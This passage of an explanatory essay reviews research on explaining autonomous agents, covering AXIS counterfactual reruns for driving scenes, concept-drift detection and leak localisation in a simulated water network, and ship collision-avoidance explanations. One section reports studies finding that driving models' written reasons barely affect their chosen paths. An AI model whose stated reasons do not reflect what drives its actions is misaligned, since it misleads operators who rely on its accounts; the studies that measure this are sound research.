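Most of the support comes from remove(1). Without vehicle 1, vehicle 0 does not change lanes, so the lane change depended on vehicle 1 in some way. The rerun that holds vehicle 0 in its lane shows what vehicle 0 gained by changing lanes. Neither rerun establishes that vehicle 1's cutting in caused the lane change, because remove(1) also removes vehicle 1's braking and its presence on the road. In another run on the same question, the language model DeepSeek-R1 reported a more precise test, in which it prevented vehicle 1's manoeuvre and vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. The researchers' own account of the scene adds that vehicle 0 inferred from the braking that vehicle 1 was about to turn. The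 language model could have tested this by letting vehicle 1 cut in and then keep its speed.

The evidence for ruling out vehicle 2 as a cause is much weaker, because it doesn't come from a rerun. The language model looked up that vehicle 2 was giving way and concluded that it had no influence. That agrees with the researchers' account, but a waiting car can affect other drivers, who may keep clear in case it pulls out. The query remove(2) would have tested this directly. If vehicle 0 still changed lanes, the lane change didn't depend on vehicle 2.

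### Why a rerun is evidence

The researchers also gave GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, the text of the scene but no access to the simulator. It wrote that vehicle 1 had moved right and ahead, "creating space", and that vehicle 0 had taken the opportunity to improve its driving conditions. This explanation is fluent and mentions real events, but it gives the wrong reason for vehicle 0's behavior.

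The recording alone can't expose the mistake, because both stories fit what it shows, which is vehicle 1 moving right and vehicle 0 then moving left. The stories differ on what vehicle 0 would do without vehicle 1. If vehicle 0 was taking advantage of free space on the left, it should still move left, since the left lane would have been free all along. If vehicle 1 was blocking its path, vehicle 0 should stay where it is. In the rerun without vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays, which counts against GPT-4.1's story.

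Like the faithfulness test for the waste-store rover, a rerun can mislead when the agent had two reasons for an action and either was sufficient. If vehicle 0 had also needed the left lane for a later turn, it would have changed lanes even without vehicle 1, and the result of remove(1) would have wrongly suggested that vehicle 1 played no part in the decision.

The comparison also works only if nothing else differs between the two runs. *ICR-Drive* (2026), which tests how driving agents respond to reworded instructions, follows the usual precaution of using the same map, weather, traffic density and random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's chance events) for each pair of runs. AXIS needs a similar precaution because one of its planning algorithms, Monte Carlo tree search, relies on random sampling. Such a planner could choose different actions in two runs of an identical scene, and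 AXIS runs each query only once.

A driving agent's stated reason can match what the car does without having much influence on it, so asking for the reason is no substitute for an experiment. Some recent driving models write a reason before they produce a path for the car. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed what these reasons said and measured how far the path moved, allowing for the effect of rewording alone. They compared this with the movement caused by blanking the cameras. In two of the four models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning moved the path by an average of 3% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by 16% as much. Yet AutoVLA's path went to the side named in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. The path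 of another model, Alpamayo-1.5, went to the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes.

Two other studies had similar results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The model's paths were nearly identical as long as it had its camera images or its record of recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning from a driving model's training hardly changed its planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot.

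AXIS avoids this problem by experimenting on the agent instead of asking it. But a language model still writes the final explanation, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches the reruns.

### How well the explanations scored

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles and 22 user questions in total. Everyone drives sensibly in five scenarios, another vehicle behaves erratically in two, and a vehicle is hidden from view in three. They ran AXIS with each of five language models from 2024 and 2025. As a baseline, each model also explained the scenes without the simulator.

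No people rated the explanations. A sixth language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, did all the scoring:

- For correctness, it compared each explanation with the researchers' own account of the scene and gave a mark from 1 to 5.
- For prediction, it read the scene and the explanation, then picked vehicle 0's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each. It also did this without an explanation.
- For preference, it rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether it helped in judging when to trust the car.

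The table gives each model's result without the simulator, then with AXIS. It gives predictions as numbers of questions, converted from the paper's percentages.

| Language model | Correctness (1–5) | Goals predicted (of 22) | Next actions predicted (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
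| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. The standard errors are around 0.3, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Goal prediction improved for four models, by three to five questions each. Next-action prediction improved for two models and got worse for three. Claude correctly predicted about 12 of 22 goals and 12 of 22 actions without an explanation, so several explanations, including some from AXIS, did not help.

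Preference scores rose clearly for DeepSeek-V3 (2.69 to 3.49), fell for GPT-4.1 and Llama, and hardly moved for the other two. Claude often marked explanations down for lacking exact times and distances. This is partly unfair to AXIS, because it instructs the language model to leave out raw data, and people might well prefer the shorter explanations.

The correctness scores also depend on how the researchers picked the explanations. For AXIS, they used the rounds that the same judge had given the best combined marks for preference and correctness, while the baseline had only one attempt. The 2025 version also gives averages over all rounds for each scenario. Weighted by the number of questions, these averages still show a gain for three models, but Llama rises only from 3.14 to 3.17 and DeepSeek-R1 falls from 3.73 to 3.66. This comparison puts AXIS at a disadvantage because it includes explanations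 written after a single query. Even by this measure, all five models improved on the lane-change scenario, with GPT-4.1 rising from 2.33 to 3.78.

AXIS did worst in the kinds of scenes where an operator would most want help. In one, vehicle 1 stops at a crossroads as if waiting to turn left, then drives straight on and hits vehicle 0, which has begun to turn. The language models mostly ignored the erratic driving and focused on vehicle 0. They seemed to assume that everyone follows the rules, and they never tried a simulation in which a vehicle broke them. In another scene, a building hides an approaching car, and vehicle 0 stops because it infers the car's presence from the behaviour of a third vehicle. Although the prompt included a warning that some vehicles might be hidden, the language models either missed the hidden car's role or treated every vehicle except vehicle 0 as hidden.

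### Where reruns can mislead

The simulator matched the original scenes unusually well in these tests because those scenes were also simulated. With a real car, an investigator can rerun the software, but the simulator has to reconstruct the street scene around the car.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show how this can fail with learned simulators, which generate video of what a car's camera would see. Suppose a red car pulled out of a side street, and someone asks what would have happened if the agent had accelerated. The answer should still include the red car. Zhang and colleagues describe three steps for getting this right:

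1. Use the whole recording, including what happened after the moment in question, to infer the state of the world.
2. Replace the agent's action.
3. Predict what follows.

Learned simulators usually skip the first step. They generate a plausible future from the footage before the change, and the red car may never appear in it. Formally, they sample from p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the resulting video, H is the earlier footage and a′ is the new action. Answering the question requires p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺), which also conditions on F⁺, the footage of what actually happened next.

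To measure the error, the researchers built 186 cases in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator where they could rerun the same world to get the true answer. They scored each generated video from 0 (resembling a run without the event) to 1 (resembling the true rerun). Two learned simulators averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the simulator and the method of comparing images. When they carried over what the recording had shown, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. AXIS also cuts off the recording at the chosen time and simulates forward from there. This is harmless if the simulator already contains every vehicle, but with a recording of a real street, AXIS could lose the red car.

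Zhang and colleagues consider only about a second after the change, when other drivers have had little time to respond. The lane-change example covers several seconds, so the other vehicles' reactions matter. If vehicle 1 repeated its recorded movements while vehicle 0 stayed in its lane, the two might collide, and the explanation would be that the lane change had prevented a crash, even though a real driver might have braked. An earlier simulator had this weakness because it replayed recorded traffic. *BirdDreams* (2026) generates the other vehicles' reactions, and people who compared videos from the two systems found its traffic more realistic. Traffic can look realistic, however, without matching what those particular drivers would have done. The same manoeuvre can also provoke different reactions, so *BirdDreams* produces several futures from one starting scene. A result such as "vehicle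 0 stayed in its lane in nine of ten reruns" would be more informative to an operator than one rerun, and the same applies to replaying a language-model agent's run with one step altered.

The explanation also depends on the choice of queries, because AXIS can find only causes that the language model chooses to test. In round seven, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it hadn't tested before and based its explanation on that result alone. The scores fell, then mostly recovered in the next round. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest on correctness because it used remove and whatif too little. That is doubtful, since DeepSeek-V3 also scored lowest without the simulator, and AXIS improved its score more than those of three other models. Still, an operator who could see the list of queries would learn that the model never tested vehicle 2, which the final explanation doesn't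 mention.

Reruns could in principle also help answer "what should I do now?", because an operator can use a whatif query to try out an order before giving it, much like the waste-store rover's dry run. But Zhang and colleagues' method is meant for analysing incidents afterwards, and at 90 to 108 seconds per case it is too slow for a stopped robotaxi whose remote staff have to answer at once.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method that needs no reruns. It counts how often a vehicle takes each action in each kind of situation, and uses these counts to estimate how likely the vehicle is to fulfil a given desire, such as avoiding collisions. It treats that probability as the strength of the vehicle's intention. The answer to "why did it stop?" might then be that the car had a strong intention to avoid a collision. The method works on recordings of real driving, but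 the answer gives the purpose of stopping without identifying the vehicle that made it necessary. Montese also notes that a high value may mean only that the goal was easy to reach.

### Whether people can predict a team of robots

AXIS left open whether such explanations help people. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested explanations with people, using a simulated search-and-rescue team. Each robot has its own policy and sees only what is nearby, so there is no central plan and the order of tasks can vary from run to run.

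Their method also relies on a simulator, but it runs the team many times without altering anything. For each run, it draws a diagram of which robots completed which tasks, with arrows between tasks whose order is certain. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, either could have come first. From these diagrams the method answers three types of question:

- **When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?** It looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates the points where they complete C from the other points in the runs. The answer might be that task A must be complete and task B may need to be.
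- **Why don't they do C when only A is complete?** It compares the user's situation with the runs in which they did C and reports what is missing, for example that B may need to be complete.
- **What do the robots do after C?** It lists the tasks that certainly follow and those that may follow.

Twenty-one people, with an average age of 24, answered prediction questions using these explanations and a baseline. The baseline explained each robot separately, merged the results and left out anything uncertain. With the new explanations, participants got significantly more answers right on all three types of question, without taking longer. The differences were more than two standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including trust.

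Part of the difference probably comes from the test. In one example, the explanation lists the tasks that will or may follow once robot 2 has checked the stairs, and participants then select all the tasks that could follow. Anyone who reads the list can answer, while a baseline that omits the uncertain tasks leaves out part of the answer. Gyevnar and Towers warn against giving the answer away like this. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how well people would have predicted what the robots would do by watching them.

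The word "must" in these explanations can also mislead, because it is based on a pattern across unaltered runs. If the robots always do A before C only because A is on the way, the explanation can list A as a requirement for C when it isn't one. An operator who wants to cancel A to save time could check whether C requires it by rerunning the mission without A.

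## A monitoring system that must say what changed

AXIS answered questions about a lane change that the user had already noticed. People who supervise a water network often have only columns of pressure readings from which to work out whether an underground pipe has begun to leak. They need to know whether, when and where the readings changed, and they need a description of the change that helps them decide whether to send a repair crew.

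Researchers at Bielefeld University have worked on all four tasks using L-Town, a simulated network that resembles part of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus. The area they study has 661 junctions, 764 pipes and only 29 pressure sensors, which each give a reading every 15 minutes. Utilities rarely know exactly when and where past leaks began, so the researchers simulate leaks to have correct answers to check against. The leaks are 7 to 19 mm wide. People can't see the smaller ones on a plot of the pressures, even when a line marks when they start.

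### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines drift in terms of D_t, the probability distribution that produces the data at time t. If two times s and t are drawn at random, according to how often observations arrive, the process has drift when the probability that D_s ≠ D_t is greater than zero. A difference too brief for any sample to catch therefore doesn't count.

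An equivalent definition, more useful in practice, is that drift exists exactly when the data X and the time of observation T are statistically dependent. For example, if someone can guess better than chance whether an undated set of 29 L-Town pressures came from March or April, the pressures have drifted. Several of the methods below train a classifier to make this guess.

Many systems also predict an outcome Y from inputs X, so it matters which part of the process changed. In virtual drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes. For example, a car detector trained on photographs from sunny days might be used in rain, but what counts as a car stays the same. In real drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), changes. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) constructs a pure case in which two groups of data points swap labels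 while the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so a monitor that receives only inputs can't detect the swap.

Drift can be abrupt or slow, and old distributions can return. The difference between a Sunday and a Monday also counts as drift under the formal definition, so a leak detector has to ignore most of the drift in its data.

### Whether the stream changed, and when

A cumulative-sum detector, a type of method that dates from the 1950s, adds up small excesses until they become hard to attribute to chance. Suppose the meter on a district's supply pipe normally reads 10 litres per second. After each reading x_t, the detector computes

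S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 10 − 0.5),

starting from S_0 = 0, and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds 4. The 0.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would build up a credit that hid a later rise.

| Reading | Reading − 10.5 | S_t | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2 | no |
| 12 | 1.5 | 3.5 | no |
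| 13 | 2.5 | 6 | yes |

The fifth reading triggers the alarm. The sum was last zero after the first reading, so a reasonable estimate is that the change began with the second.

A threshold of 1.5 would have raised the alarm at the third reading, but it would also have raised one during a harmless run of 10, 11, 11, 10, 12, when the sum goes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 2. A threshold of 4 raises no alarm during that run. A threshold of 8 would filter out even more noise, but it would not have detected the real change until a sixth reading, even if the flow had stayed at 13. Documentation from the software company SAS describes a common way to choose a threshold, which is to make the average run length (the expected number of samples before an alarm) long when nothing has shifted and short when something has.

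In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) measured this trade-off with two agents learning a task together. One agent sees the colour of the goal and sends a message to the other, which reads it and moves. Halfway through training, at episode 20,000, the researchers changed either the colours of the landmarks or the reward rule. The detectors received only the team's total reward for each episode.

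The researchers' own detector, Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), averages the last eight rewards, measures how sharply that average is changing, and tests whether recent values of this measure are distributed differently from earlier ones. They compared it with a version that tests the average directly and another that tests the raw rewards. The table gives means over three runs.

| Detector | What changed | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Repeat alarms after detection |
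|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Reward rule | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| PPR | Colours | 262 | 8 | 10 |
| Average only | Reward rule | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Average only | Colours | 52 | 300 | 296 |
| Raw rewards | Reward rule | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Raw rewards | Colours | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

The average-only detector had the shortest delay, but this means very little because it raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before anything changed, or one every 67 episodes. Random alarms at that rate would also catch the change after an average of about 67 episodes. PPR raised a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so its delay of about 250 episodes is much better than chance. Even so, its operator would see roughly 20 alarms in a run with one real change, and couldn't tell from the alarms alone which one was right.

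Water pressure rises and falls with people's daily routines, so a detector with a fixed target could raise an alarm every morning. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, dealt with this by comparing two consecutive weeks, each with the same mix of mornings, nights and weekends. With one-day windows, weekends looked like changes, and with windows of two weeks or more, the seasons had a stronger effect than the leak.

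Many existing leak detectors predict the pressure with a model and raise an alarm when the prediction error grows. In the L-Town network, this worked reasonably well for leaks of 15 to 19 mm when the model estimated each sensor's pressure from the others. Small leaks were barely distinguishable from normal operation because the models still predicted accurately and the error hardly grew. Training a classifier to tell one week from the next worked better. It gave usable warnings of large leaks about a day after they began and could detect 7 mm leaks after five days. These results show how well each method separates leaks from normal operation in general, so a utility would still have to find out how many false alarms to expect when detecting leaks that quickly.

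None of these detectors identifies what happened. A burst pipe, a hot afternoon, a faulty meter, or a valve that the control software opened could each produce the readings 10, 11, 12, 12, 13.

### Where it changed

A leak changes the water pressure, most strongly nearby, while a faulty sensor changes only its own column of data. *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations* (Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) proves that, if the network settles quickly enough after a disturbance, a leak's effect on average pressures shrinks exponentially with the number of pipes between the leak and the sensor.

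Their method needs no map of the pipes:

1. A drift detector supplies the time of the change.
2. A classifier learns to tell readings from before that time apart from readings after it.
3. An importance score shows which sensors the classifier relies on. One way to compute it is to shuffle one sensor's readings and see how much worse the classifier gets.
4. The sensor with the highest score marks the place to look.

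The table compares two versions of this method with simpler ones. The distance is the average number of steps along the pipes from the chosen sensor to the leak. The F1 score accounts for both missed and wrongly reported faults, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Distance to the leak | F1 for sensor faults |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.8 | 0.04 |
| Largest change in average pressure | 7.7 | 0.88 |
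| Logistic regression | 9.4 | 0.40 |
| Random forest, shuffled readings | 5.1 | 0.96 |
| Extra trees, built-in importance | 5.6 | 0.99 |

With 29 sensors for 661 junctions, five steps is close to the best possible, and the tree-based methods usually picked the nearest sensor. A repair crew would still have several streets to search. Accuracy was also uneven; for instance, the strong inflow hid small leaks near the point where water enters the network.

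A low score doesn't show that a sensor was unaffected by the leak. On average, fewer than two of the three highest-scoring sensors were among the three nearest to the leak, probably because the classifier needs little else once it has data from the nearest sensor. The researchers also tested leaks and sensor faults separately, so the results don't show whether the method can tell them apart. A utility needs to know which has occurred to decide whether to dig up a road or replace a gauge.

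On a simulated power grid with five measuring points, the best F1 score for sensor faults was only 0.66, against 0.20 for random choice. Each point represents one household, whose consumption is much more erratic than that of the groups of households in L-Town. The method also works without being given the time of the change. In *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023), a version that learns continuously identified two faulty L-Town sensors, though with some delay.

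### Describing the change to a person

The message "Sensor 14 changed most" gives the location of a change, but an operator may also need to know how the current readings differ from earlier ones. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to explaining changes than to detecting them. One of the earlier attempts to explain changes, *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder and Hammer, 2020), shows people pairs of typical examples from before and after the change.

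To find good examples, the method first estimates when a given data point x is likely to have occurred. Let p_x be the resulting probabilities over the time periods, H(p_x) their entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and n the number of periods. The identifiability of x is

i(x) = 1 − H(p_x) / log n.

With two periods, a data point that is equally likely in both has i(x) = 0, and one that occurs only in the later period has i(x) = 1. If the odds are 90 to 10 that a point came from one period rather than the other, i(x) is about 0.53. A reading that happened only once could score 1, so the method multiplies i(x) by how common the data point is: C(x) = P(x) · i(x). It looks for points where C is highest, then pairs each one with the most similar point from the other period. For L-Town, an operator might see readings from a typical Tuesday morning after the leak beside those from the most similar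 morning before it, with the difference at each sensor.

Hinder and Hammer tested this on data where they knew what had changed. In one test, squares of a checkerboard pattern appeared or vanished between two periods, and the researchers counted how many squares the explanations got wrong. In another, the data were handwritten digits: 1 and 3 occurred only before the change, 7 and 8 only after it, and 4 throughout. The method correctly treated the 4s as irrelevant and tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s. These pairs are easy to read, but they could suggest that 1s turned into 7s, when the 1s stopped appearing and the 7s started.

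Hinder and Hammer also used records from the electricity market in south-east Australia, split at 2 May 1997, when a new national market allowed trading between states. The explanation singled out demand in Victoria and power transfers between states. It also showed that the new data included both old and new kinds of situations. However, the dataset has no values for Victoria or for transfers before that date, and constants fill the gap. The method would therefore have found a change in those columns even if trading and electricity use had not changed. The explanation described the change in the data correctly, but an operator could easily mistake it for a change in the market. They did not test whether people understood the pairs.

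### Which mechanism changed

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by its cause. It represents the world as a structural causal model, in which each variable has its own equation, X_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i), where pa_i are the variables that directly affect X_i and U_i are outside influences. Drift is a change in some part of this system. The table gives hypothetical examples for software that predicts the water pressure at a school. Its last two columns summarise what the researchers observed in simulated data.

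| Type of drift | What changes | Example | Do the inputs shift? | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | A variable with no causes in the model | The summer is hotter than usual | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous | How one input depends on others | A hosepipe ban changes how demand responds to heat | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Confounder | Something that affects both an input and the outcome | There are more holidays, when staff slow the pumps and people use less water | Yes | Moderate |
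| Target | How the outcome depends on its causes | A pipe beside the school leaks | No | Moderate to high |
| Structural | Which variables affect which | A new pipe connects the next district | Varies | Varies |

Confounder drift is the easiest to misinterpret. In a medical example from Barboza and colleagues, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases rises, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment works as well as ever for each kind of patient. Someone who watches only that link might withdraw a good treatment.

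To see whether the types of drift leave recognisable traces, the researchers generated streams of 20,000 data points with a change every 2,000. They measured how far the inputs shifted and how much a model fitted to recent data disagreed with one fitted to the original data. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all raised both measures, and their ranges for lost accuracy overlap, so the researchers' summary supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that each type has a characteristic signature. An operator who sees both measures rise can rule out target drift as the sole cause, but little else. Target drift can also stay hidden when one of the inputs is a consequence of the outcome, because the software can rely on that input instead. When two types occurred together, their effects generally added up, and the researchers leave open how to separate them.

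In *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) ask which variables someone would have to control to bring the earlier distribution back. They add time to the causal graph as a variable that nothing else affects. If an arrow runs directly from time to a variable, that variable's own mechanism has changed. Any other variable that changed did so only because something upstream did. In their example, a street is dry in the evening because a timer has switched off the sprinkler. The arrow from time leads to the sprinkler, so the sprinkler is the variable to control. But it used to switch off when it rained, so leaving it on in all weather would create a new change. The intervention therefore has to take the rain into account.

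The researchers tested this by introducing changes into data resembling two real datasets. The algorithm that reconstructs the causal graph found only 19 of 38 arrows correctly in the census data and 8 of 26 in the data about Portuguese pupils. It was much better at finding the arrow from time. After the researchers made women in the census data more likely to work in science and technology, it linked time to occupation in nine of ten runs. After they enrolled more girls in a school support programme, it linked time to school support in all ten. These changes were abrupt, and a gradual change, such as a slow leak, would probably be harder to attribute.

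This method comes closer than the others to showing an operator what to do now, because its explanation identifies something to act on. It doesn't include the cost of acting, so a utility would still have to decide whether a leak justifies closing a road tonight.

### Explanations that go out of date

Drift can also make an existing explanation less accurate. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied this with software that flags unusual card transactions as possible fraud. Ozechi trained the software on the earliest 60% of the data and divided the rest into four consecutive periods of 59,054 transactions each. In each period, between 54% and 70% of the inputs had shifted significantly, but tests found no change in the relation between inputs and fraud.

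Each explanation ranks the inputs that made a transaction look suspicious. To test faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the top five inputs with typical values and measured how much the suspicion score moved. The average change fell from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the fourth, a relative fall of 9.1%. Ozechi then retrained the detector on newer data and tested the old explanations on it. Replacing their top five inputs moved the score 72% to 77% as much as replacing those from fresh explanations, with no downward trend over the four periods, and about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing five random inputs.

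An old explanation is therefore still informative, but an auditor who wants to know why the current model flagged a payment should generate a new one. The 9.1% fall is harder to interpret because the explanations also spread their weight over more inputs during the same periods. Replacing the five most important inputs would then move the score less, even if the ranking were still correct. The study also covers only one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

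A change in a model's explanations can sometimes give early warning that its predictions will fail. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) considers a model that can recognise something by either of two patterns, A or B. If drift erodes A first, the model relies more on B, and the explanation changes while the predictions are still right. There is no advance warning if A and B disappear together, or if the damage comes from something the explanation doesn't track.

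### Changes that the agent causes

Pressure sensors only record what happens in the network, but an agent that controls the pumps and valves also changes it, which affects later readings. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, separates the effects of a person's earlier actions, including delayed effects, from events that occur independently. A simulator can label each change when it creates it, but an operator has to infer the source from the readings alone.

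What counts as outside also depends on which agent is considered. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each agent has its own boundary with its environment, which includes the other agents. When two agents learn together, as in Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's experiment, each one's environment changes whenever the other improves, even if the landmarks and the reward stay the same.

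An agent's behaviour also determines which changes it can notice. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) studies novelty, a sudden change in the rules of an agent's environment. In one test, a door that opened with a yellow key starts to require a blue one, with no visible sign of the change. An agent that tries the yellow key finds out at once. In another test, lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on, which opens a shortcut. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may never discover this, and Dreamer, one of the three agents compared, never found the shortcut. Its log would contain no sign of a change. A report of "no change detected" therefore covers only the places the agent has visited and the actions it has tried.

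To separate an agent's effects from outside changes, an investigator can estimate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the pressure at a junction was 50 metres (utilities often give pressure as the height of a column of water). The agent partly closes a valve, and the pressure is now 42. A simulation of the same period without the agent's action gives 47. Then

42 − 50 = (42 − 47) + (47 − 50) = −5 − 3.

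The agent's action accounts for 5 metres of the 8-metre drop, and outside changes, such as a leak or higher demand, account for the other 3. An operator who only compared the situation before and after the action would have blamed the agent for the whole drop.

The reverse comparison keeps the agents active and removes the outside change. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva plotted the team's rewards beside those from matched runs without the outside change. Since the agents kept learning in both, learning alone can't explain a consistent gap between the curves. The gap was clear when the reward rule changed but small when the colours changed.

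A no-action baseline can fail in several ways:

- **"No action" may be ambiguous.** For a valve controller, it could mean leaving the valve where it is, returning it to a fixed timetable or opening it fully. Each choice gives a different baseline and a different share of the blame.
- **The simulation may be wrong.** An accurate model of a water network needs pipe diameters, elevations and current demand, which utilities often don't have. If the true no-action pressure was 44 instead of 47, the agent caused a drop of only 2 metres.
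- **Causes may combine.** Suppose that closing the valve without the outside change would have lowered the pressure by only 2 metres. The outside change alone lowers it by 3, and the two together by 8. The remaining 3 metres exist only because both happened, and the calculation above assigns them all to the agent.
- **Effects may come late.** If a pressure surge weakens a pipe that bursts a month later, a comparison that covers one day will miss the connection, and the burst will look like an outside event.
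- **Other people and agents may react.** Residents who get used to low pressure may install their own tanks. After a year, the world without the agent differs from any situation on record, so there is little to check the baseline against.

Poor records can make an agent's action look like a change in the environment, or make the effect of an outside schedule look like the agent's work. If nobody logs the controller's actions and it changes its routine in June, Komnick and colleagues' method could draw an arrow from time to pressure, just as it would for a leak that began in June. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) calls the second error the schedule trap and shows it with a toy system whose next state depends only on an outside schedule. The agent has no influence, but an analyst who records the schedule as the agent's action will calculate that it has complete control. The same mistake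 could occur with a pump controller that always acts at 6 a.m., just as people begin to shower. A baseline avoids it only if the simulation stops the controller and leaves the morning demand in place.

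## A ship's avoidance manoeuvre compared with the alternatives

Someone who supervises automatic collision avoidance on a ship has to judge a manoeuvre before it begins. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes a manoeuvre, shows it beside two alternatives and gives one reason for preferring it to each. The supervisor then approves the manoeuvre or takes control of the ship.

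### How the system chooses a manoeuvre

The planner is a version of the one in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro. The planner tests a fixed list of simple commands in a fast simulation. The original list combines 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port (left) to 90 degrees to starboard (right), with four propulsion settings: normal, slow, stop and full reverse. One of the 52 resulting candidates is to carry on as planned. In the basic version, the planner assumes that other vessels will keep going straight. It adds up penalties for each candidate, picks the one with the lowest total, and starts again about five seconds later with new sensor data.

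If S is the traffic situation and τ a candidate trajectory, the total is

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ),

where each f is one penalty. The proposed trajectory, τ*, has the lowest φ. The 2026 version has seven penalties. They cover the risk of collision, compliance with the international collision regulations (COLREGs), departures from the planned course and speed, and changes of course or speed since the previous run. None of them measures delay directly, but a slower speed or a wide detour costs time, so the penalties for leaving the plan partly stand in for it.

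The collision penalty rises steeply as clearance shrinks. With the settings that Johansen and colleagues call typical, it includes the factor

(1 / (t − t₀)) × (d_safe / d)⁴,

where t₀ is the present, d is the predicted distance to the other vessel at time t, and d_safe is a safe distance that the engineers choose. Beyond that distance the factor is zero. Passing at half the safe distance therefore counts 2⁴ = 16 times as much as passing at exactly the safe distance, and a close pass one minute away counts twice as much as the same pass two minutes away.

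### How it picks an alternative and a reason

One of the two options for comparison is always the original route. The other is the candidate with the lowest total penalty among those with a particular characteristic. The characteristic can be a turn to port, a turn to starboard, a lower speed, or a course closer to or farther from the original route. Jose and colleagues chose the characteristic by hand for each encounter in their study.

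To find a reason for its proposal, τ*, the system compares each of its penalties with that of the alternative, τ′. Among the penalties that are lower for the proposal, f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′), it selects the one with the largest difference. A template turns the result into a short sentence about something a navigator would recognise, such as the distance at the closest point of approach or the number of a collision rule.

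To give the supervisor time to read the explanation, the system simulates future traffic in five-second steps, reruns the planner after each step, and produces the explanation as soon as the planner departs from the original route. A map shows the proposed path in white, the alternative in orange and the original route in faint red, with dots spaced according to speed. A table beside the map lists the course and speed for each option, with the reasons underneath. Another table describes the nearby vessels.

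### Two vessels ahead

In the third trial of the study, two vessels approach the supervised vessel, a simulated 8-metre boat with a top speed of 34 knots, head-on in calm water on a ferry route. Jose and colleagues programmed the two approaching vessels to hold a straight course and take no avoiding action. Under Rule 14 of the COLREGs, vessels meeting head-on should each turn to starboard. The alternative manoeuvre shown on the screen broke a collision rule, so it was probably a turn to port.

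The table uses invented penalties to show how the system would compare the options in an encounter like this.

| Penalty | Original route | Proposed turn to starboard | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Collision rules | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Leaving the planned course and speed | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 120 | 16 | 41 |

The proposal's penalties are lower than the original route's by 86 for collision risk and 30 for the rules, so the system would cite the greater clearance. They are lower than the turn to port's by 2 for collision risk and 30 for the rules, so the system would cite Rule 14. It would not mention that the turn to port stays closer to the route, because the definition leaves out every penalty on which the alternative does better. The supervisor can see the paths on the map, but the written explanation includes only reasons that favour the proposal.

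The reasons also depend on how engineers weight the penalties. If they had set the penalty for breaking a rule at 1 instead of 30, the turn to port would have had the lowest total, 12 against 16, and the system would have proposed it.

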